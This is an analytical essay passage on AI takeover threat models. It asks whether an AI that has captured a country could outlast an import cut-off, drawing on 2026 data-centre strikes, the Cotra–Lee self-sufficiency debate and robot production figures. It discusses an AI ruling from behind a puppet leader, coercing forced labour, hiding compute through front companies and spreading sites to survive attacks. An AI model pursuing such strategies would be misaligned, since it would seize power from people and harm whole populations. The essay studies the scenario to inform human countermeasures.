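Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the attack on 1 March disabled two of Amazon's three zones in the United Arab Emirates. Storage, databases and basic computing services failed. Drones hit two sites in the Emirates directly, and another landed near a site in Bahrain. According to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), the strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from firefighting caused further damage in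 some places. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, adds that the outages affected banking and payments. Iran did much of this damage with drones, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that nobody could defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles.

The outlook for repairs kept getting worse. Two days after the first strikes, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery. Iran struck again, and Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* put the wait at several months. In mid-September AWS announced that it could not restore data customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the zones in the Emirates. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026)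 explains that the damage in Bahrain covered several zones, more than AWS had designed its backup arrangements to withstand. The three-supplier economy in the earlier example had the same weakness when one event could take out every supplier.

Most customers nevertheless resumed operations. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes AWS as saying they did so in other regions, by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. The company was also working to replace the damaged equipment. Leuna had restarted in ten days, while parts of these sites were still out of service after six months. But AWS had less reason to hurry, because its customers could go elsewhere and Iran might attack again, so its timetable is a poor guide to how fast a desperate owner could rebuild.

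### Whether a closed state could move its workloads

A captured state could copy its main model to another site in a few hours because the file is small, but it would need somewhere to run the copy. AWS's customers moved to data centres in other countries. A cut-off would deny the AI that option unless it had secretly rented space in foreign data centres through a front company. Without that space, it would need spare machines inside its borders before the attack.

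If the state with 10,000 accelerators divided them equally among four sites and never used more than 7,500 at once, it could lose any one site without reducing its work. After losing three, it would still have 2,500 accelerators, enough to screen everyone's messages and watch the most important places. An AI that prepared this way would be much harder to disable than one with a single large data centre. It would have to leave 2,500 accelerators idle, which it might accept more readily than a company would.

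Spare sites protect better against accidents than against attacks, since an attacker that knew where all four were could hit them on the same night. In a small country they would probably all be within range of the same drones. Burying them would help, and *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Emirates are considering underground data centres.

Each successful strike would also do more lasting harm than a raid on Leuna. German workers could rebuild a fuel plant with steel and concrete made at home, so the bombers had to keep coming back. A captured state without its own chip industry, like the Gulf monarchies, could salvage undamaged parts, but under a complete import cut-off it could not replace burnt AI chips. Attackers would need to find nearly all of the sites, but they might have to hit each one only once. Bombing the power stations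 instead would mostly hurt civilians, since the data centres could run on their own generators or solar panels.

### Whether an AI would find substitutes faster

Much of the work of substitution is finding out who has what. In wartime Germany, steelmakers' customers hoarded steel, and the air force and the armaments ministry ran separate production programmes. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey judged that top government management was probably inefficient throughout the war. An AI with access to every stock list in the country might find unused bearings within hours. It could also test thousands of redesigned parts in simulation, and would have no ministers disputing who should give up supplies.

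In the formula, better planning would raise s. If half of an input with a weight of 5 per cent remained, raising s from 0.1 to 0.5 would lift output from 69 to 95 per cent of normal. If only a tenth remained, the same change would lift output from 14 to 69 per cent, so good planning would help most in the worst shortages. But planning could not make a jet engine burn coal, and some substitutes would need machines that the country did not have.

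The stock lists might also be wrong. A mechanic who hated the AI could report a working pump as broken, and a factory manager who feared it could hide a breakdown. In an open economy, a high price encourages people to bring out hidden supplies and look for substitutes that no planner has thought of. A captured state could offer rewards too, but people might not trust it to pay. Without capable robots, workers would still have to install each substitute.

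Efficiency could make the state more fragile. Wartime Germany recovered from the early raids partly because much of its industry worked only one shift a day and had spare machines. An AI that put every machine and worker to full use would have no spare capacity after an attack, unless it deliberately kept reserves. Outsiders could also use AI to predict which substitutes the state would turn to, and attack or embargo those at the same time as the original targets. Nobody has tested an AI planner in an economy under siege, so its advantage over a human ministry is speculative.

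## How soon an AI could do without outside supply

A captured state depends on imports only until its AI can replace them. Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI systems could run their whole supply chain without people, and one closed country would probably get there later than the world as a whole. But an AI whose only goal was to stay in power could manage with much less than that, because it would need few new chips and would have a whole population to put to work.

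### What self-sufficiency would take

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence". By her definition, a population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, using the chips, factories, power stations and robots it already had.

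An AI without outside supply would first have to keep the power on. Robots would have to maintain the power stations, the grid and the data centres, and eventually replace them. For a while the AI could grow by running more copies of itself on the same chips. To grow further, it would have to mine very pure quartz, make chips from it, and build new buildings and power plants. It would also need robots that can build and repair other robots. Cotra expects it to need new science in the long run, because its old sources of power and raw materials would run out.

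Self-sufficiency in this sense depends on deployment as well as skill. If people still do the repairs at power stations, the AI isn't self-sufficient, even if it could do them with robots. Cotra doubts that deployment would lag behind skill by more than a couple of years, since AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate whatever they could. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she put the chance of it arriving by the end of 2026 at 2.5 per cent.

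A captured state could get by with less than this, because it would not have to grow. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could just barely keep an industry producing without human workers. No major industry has reached that point, though she thinks AI research is close. A chip line at that level would fail as a business, but it might still make enough accelerators to replace the 900 that the hypothetical state loses each year.

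### Cotra and Lee on robots and fabs

Cotra defended her ten-year forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never arrives.

Much of Lee's caution comes from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University in Virginia, where small wheeled robots were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a great deal since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, the need for human labour and thin profits held them back.

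Much of the disagreement is about robots' hands. Lee points out that a human hand has a great many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. Cotra suspects that robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies, as self-driving cars were. If so, better AI would quickly make the existing robots useful. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) supports her with older examples of people working with crude hands. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with a two-fingered metal hook that has no sense of touch. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if somebody redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

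Lee's point about repair is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades, but nobody would buy a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out. An engineer at a warehouse robotics company told the Chinese outlet Yicai that the leading makers' hands last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps (*人形机器人的寿命短板*, 2026). A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so a hand may fail after about a month. Another company said that some of its hands broke after lifting five kilograms about 50 times, which the manufacturer called an isolated case.

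If each robot wore out one hand a month, 10,000 one-handed robots would need 120,000 new hands a year, roughly ten times what this leading manufacturer shipped in 2025. Simple two-fingered grippers last much longer but can handle fewer kinds of object.

Cotra and Lee are closer on the speed of production than their forecasts suggest. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee accepted that costs and output become predictable once such growth has started, but he still thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

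Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. Reaching 10 million a year would take a little over nine doublings, which is less than five years at that pace but more than nine years if output doubles once a year. They distrust the recent pace as a guide to future growth because output started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

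The scarcest parts of a humanoid robot are precision reducers, the gears that reduce a motor's speed to increase its force at each joint. The world's current output of these is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. New factories take six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. If robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think that output of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume human managers and workers throughout, so output could be higher if robots helped to build robots.

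Lee's last argument is that chipmaking depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and never write down. Thousands of people in Taiwan, for example, each know which settings a particular machine needs. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra replies that chipmakers will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

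Lee doubted that automating fabs would pay so well, since machines already do most of the routine work, but said he didn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view. Samsung's behaviour supports Cotra's view. TechNews's *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子* (2026) reports that the company has built a platform for sharing live production data with its equipment and parts suppliers, as a step towards fabs that AI runs without staff. Such data would capture many of the settings Lee has in mind, though probably not what workers know by touch, such as how a bolt feels when it is about to strip.

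Cotra also sees a path without robots, in which a superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks something like this could work eventually but might take decades to develop. There is no production record to extrapolate from, so this path mostly adds uncertainty about how early an AI could do without outside supply.

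### Why an AI would keep people alive

The AI Impacts essay argues that an AI that killed everyone would doom itself unless it could already run the grid and make chips on its own. It could be sure of this only by practising, and people would notice it practising chip manufacture far more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. An AI might instead enslave or persuade people with the right skills, but the essay argues that this would be difficult because they live all over the world.

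A reader commented below the essay that it overstates the AI's problems by "failing to notice obvious partial mitigations". An AI could salvage chips from homes and offices, keep them cool and run them on solar panels without a grid. Over decades, it could learn to make simple chips by slow methods that no company would pay for, such as drawing each circuit with a beam of electrons. These measures wouldn't amount to a modern chip industry, but they might keep an AI running until it had built one. They rebut the claim that the AI would certainly doom itself, but they don't remove the risk, and a cautious AI would still prefer to have people around.

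In a captured state, the AI would therefore have a good reason to make the population work rather than kill it.

### One country instead of the world

Neither Cotra nor Lee discusses the case of a single country, so we can only infer how their arguments apply to a captured state. The milestone becomes harder to reach in one respect. When the AI in Cotra's thought experiment needs quartz or a lithography machine, it can send robots to the mine or the factory. For a captured state's AI, most of these places would be abroad, along with the engineers whose tacit knowledge it needed. Lee remarks that if an economy needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be in Chile to deal with whatever the machines can't do.

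Binder calculates from American government tables of what 402 industries buy from each other that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. It would take several years to reach that rate, since even electricity generation would need about four years for its first doubling. But the calculation assumes that all of these industries already exist. A small closed autocracy might have no domestic producer in a hundred of them, and its AI would have to create those industries before any doubling could begin. A captured China would have far fewer gaps, even in chipmaking.

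The milestone is easier to reach in another respect, because people can do what robots can't. Cotra and Lee discuss a weaker version in which AI makes all the decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces that tell them where to put their hands. Lee thinks this could be possible ten years or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it, but in a captured state with automated police, those who refused might lose their food.

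Cotra and Lee disagree widely about how many people an AI would need to do without outside supply. Both think today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Cotra finds it plausible that a future AI population could manage with millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee first said tens of millions of people, then said he didn't know whether the number was in the millions or the hundreds of millions, because so many small jobs are scattered around the world. In a country of 20 million, Cotra's thousands of workers could all live, well fed, in one closed town, while Lee's higher numbers would exceed the entire population.

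A captured state would need less of everything than the world does, which helps the AI, but the variety of work would shrink much less than the amount. A fab that makes 900 accelerators a year needs someone to maintain each kind of machine it uses, just as one that makes a million does.

Forced labour also suits some jobs better than others. A guard can see whether a miner is digging, but in chipmaking small lapses can ruin much of the output. If careless or resentful work spoiled 1 per cent of wafers at each of 80 printing steps, about 45 per cent would survive. At 3 per cent, fewer than 9 per cent would. But coerced experts have done difficult work. Stalin's secret police imprisoned the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, whose team then designed a successful bomber in custody. Those engineers already had their skills, whereas a captured state would have to train most of its chipmakers from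 scratch.

Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, treat human labour under AI direction as the first phase of an industrial explosion, before machines can reproduce without people. They also discuss why authoritarian regimes might have an advantage. The power to move workers and seize land would also help a captured state, but much less without foreign machines for the workers to operate.

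*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a closer parallel, in which an AI takes over one country behind a human puppet and then has robots build more robots, probably underground. The essay suggests that this might take about a year, with chip fabs as the main difficulty, and that the AI would be most vulnerable to foreign attack while it was building. It gives no calculation for the year, which looks far too short given that a single ordinary factory can take most of a year to build. The point about vulnerability is more useful, because foreign governments might notice a poor country buying machine tools it had no obvious use for, even if they couldn't tell who was behind the ruler's orders.

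### Humanoids and unmanned fabs in late 2026

Robot production has grown quickly since the forecasts, although the counts differ. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports more than 22,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of the year. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites the head of a Chinese industry body, who counted over 40,000 from China alone in the same months, or 97 per cent of the world total. The research firm Counterpoint puts the total for the first nine months at more than 38,000 (Infox.ru, *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026). Even the lower half-year count exceeds Denain and Rivière's estimate for the whole of 2025, and Counterpoint's nine-month total is more than double it.

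Far fewer humanoid robots do useful work than are installed. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* attributes most of the latest growth to theme parks, shops and public venues. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites a robotics company founder's estimate that at most a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 were really working. Agility Robotics, which has the longest commercial record in the business, sold no robots in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $174,362. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a demonstration video may show the one success in a hundred attempts.

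Chipmakers are planning to automate the jobs that Lee expected people to keep doing. Samsung has formed a robotics team for its fabs, and ETNews's *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”* (2026) reports that the company intends to evaluate the technology in 2027 and use robots from 2028. Machines already move the wafers, but people still maintain the equipment, supply parts and look after the buildings. In *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, Wang (2026) expects robots to take over routine maintenance first. Samsung, SK Hynix and the American memory maker Micron are reportedly working on common charging standards for fab robots (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). The Atlas humanoid robot will soon begin trials in a chip factory, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026).

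Before these figures came out, Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would suggest he was wrong, even if they weren't very good. By that test, the year's figures count against him, and the chipmakers' plans weaken his argument that automating fabs may not be worth the money. His argument about repair has held up well. The evidence as a whole makes a chance of less than 10 per cent of self-sufficient AI within twenty years look too low, but it gives little support to Cotra's suggestion that such AI might exist within five. Samsung's robots will only start work in 2028, and they will do one part of one industry's labour.

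Most of this progress would help AI in an open economy before it helped AI that had captured a small closed country. In the open economy, AI systems would already be running the companies that own the mines, fabs and robot factories. The TechNews headline on Samsung's plans refers to strikes that hold the company by the throat, but workers could not stop production at a fab that needed no staff, whether people or AI ran the company. The AI in the closed country would have to buy finished robots, mostly from China, and could lose that supplier in a day. So people might have less time to win back the open economy than the closed one.

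### Which happens first

Cutting off outside supply can work only if the AI's means of control fail before it learns to replace its imports. Whether its accelerators would wear out in time depends on which forecast is right. If the hypothetical state lost 9 per cent of its 10,000 accelerators a year, it would have about 3,900 left after ten years, when Cotra expects that AI could probably supply itself, but only about 90 after fifty years, Lee's median. A captured state would probably need longer than either forecast, since both are for AI that can draw on the whole world's industry. Still, if Cotra is roughly right, outsiders can't rely on the chips wearing out in time.

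Patrol machines should fail much sooner than chips, but they are also easier to make. Suppose a state has 20,000 of them and needs 5,000 to keep control. While it can import replacements, the number stays constant. Once outsiders cut off imports, it loses 30 per cent of its remaining machines each year. Seven years after taking over, the AI learns to build 3,000 a year entirely from domestic parts. Outsiders cut off imports either one year after the takeover or, because the AI hid behind the ruler and nobody was sure it was in control, after five.

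| | Cut-off after 1 year | Cut-off after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Machines left in year 5 | 4,800 | 20,000 |
| Machines left in year 7 | 2,350 | 9,800 |
| Period below 5,000 | From about year 5 until after year 8 | None |

*All figures are invented and count from the takeover.*

With the early cut-off, the AI has too few machines for more than three years. With the late one, it always has enough, because its workshops start up while it still has almost twice as many as it needs, and they can then keep the number at about 10,000. The AI and its machines are the same in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to the four years of doubt. The real difference could be larger, since an early cut-off would also keep out the machine tools that the workshops need.

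The AI could make up for a shortage of patrol machines by arming people, but then it would have to keep them loyal, as human dictators do. The early cut-off would fail too if the AI found enough willing recruits, or if nobody rose against it during those three years. By year 9 the workshops would have brought the number of machines back above 6,000.
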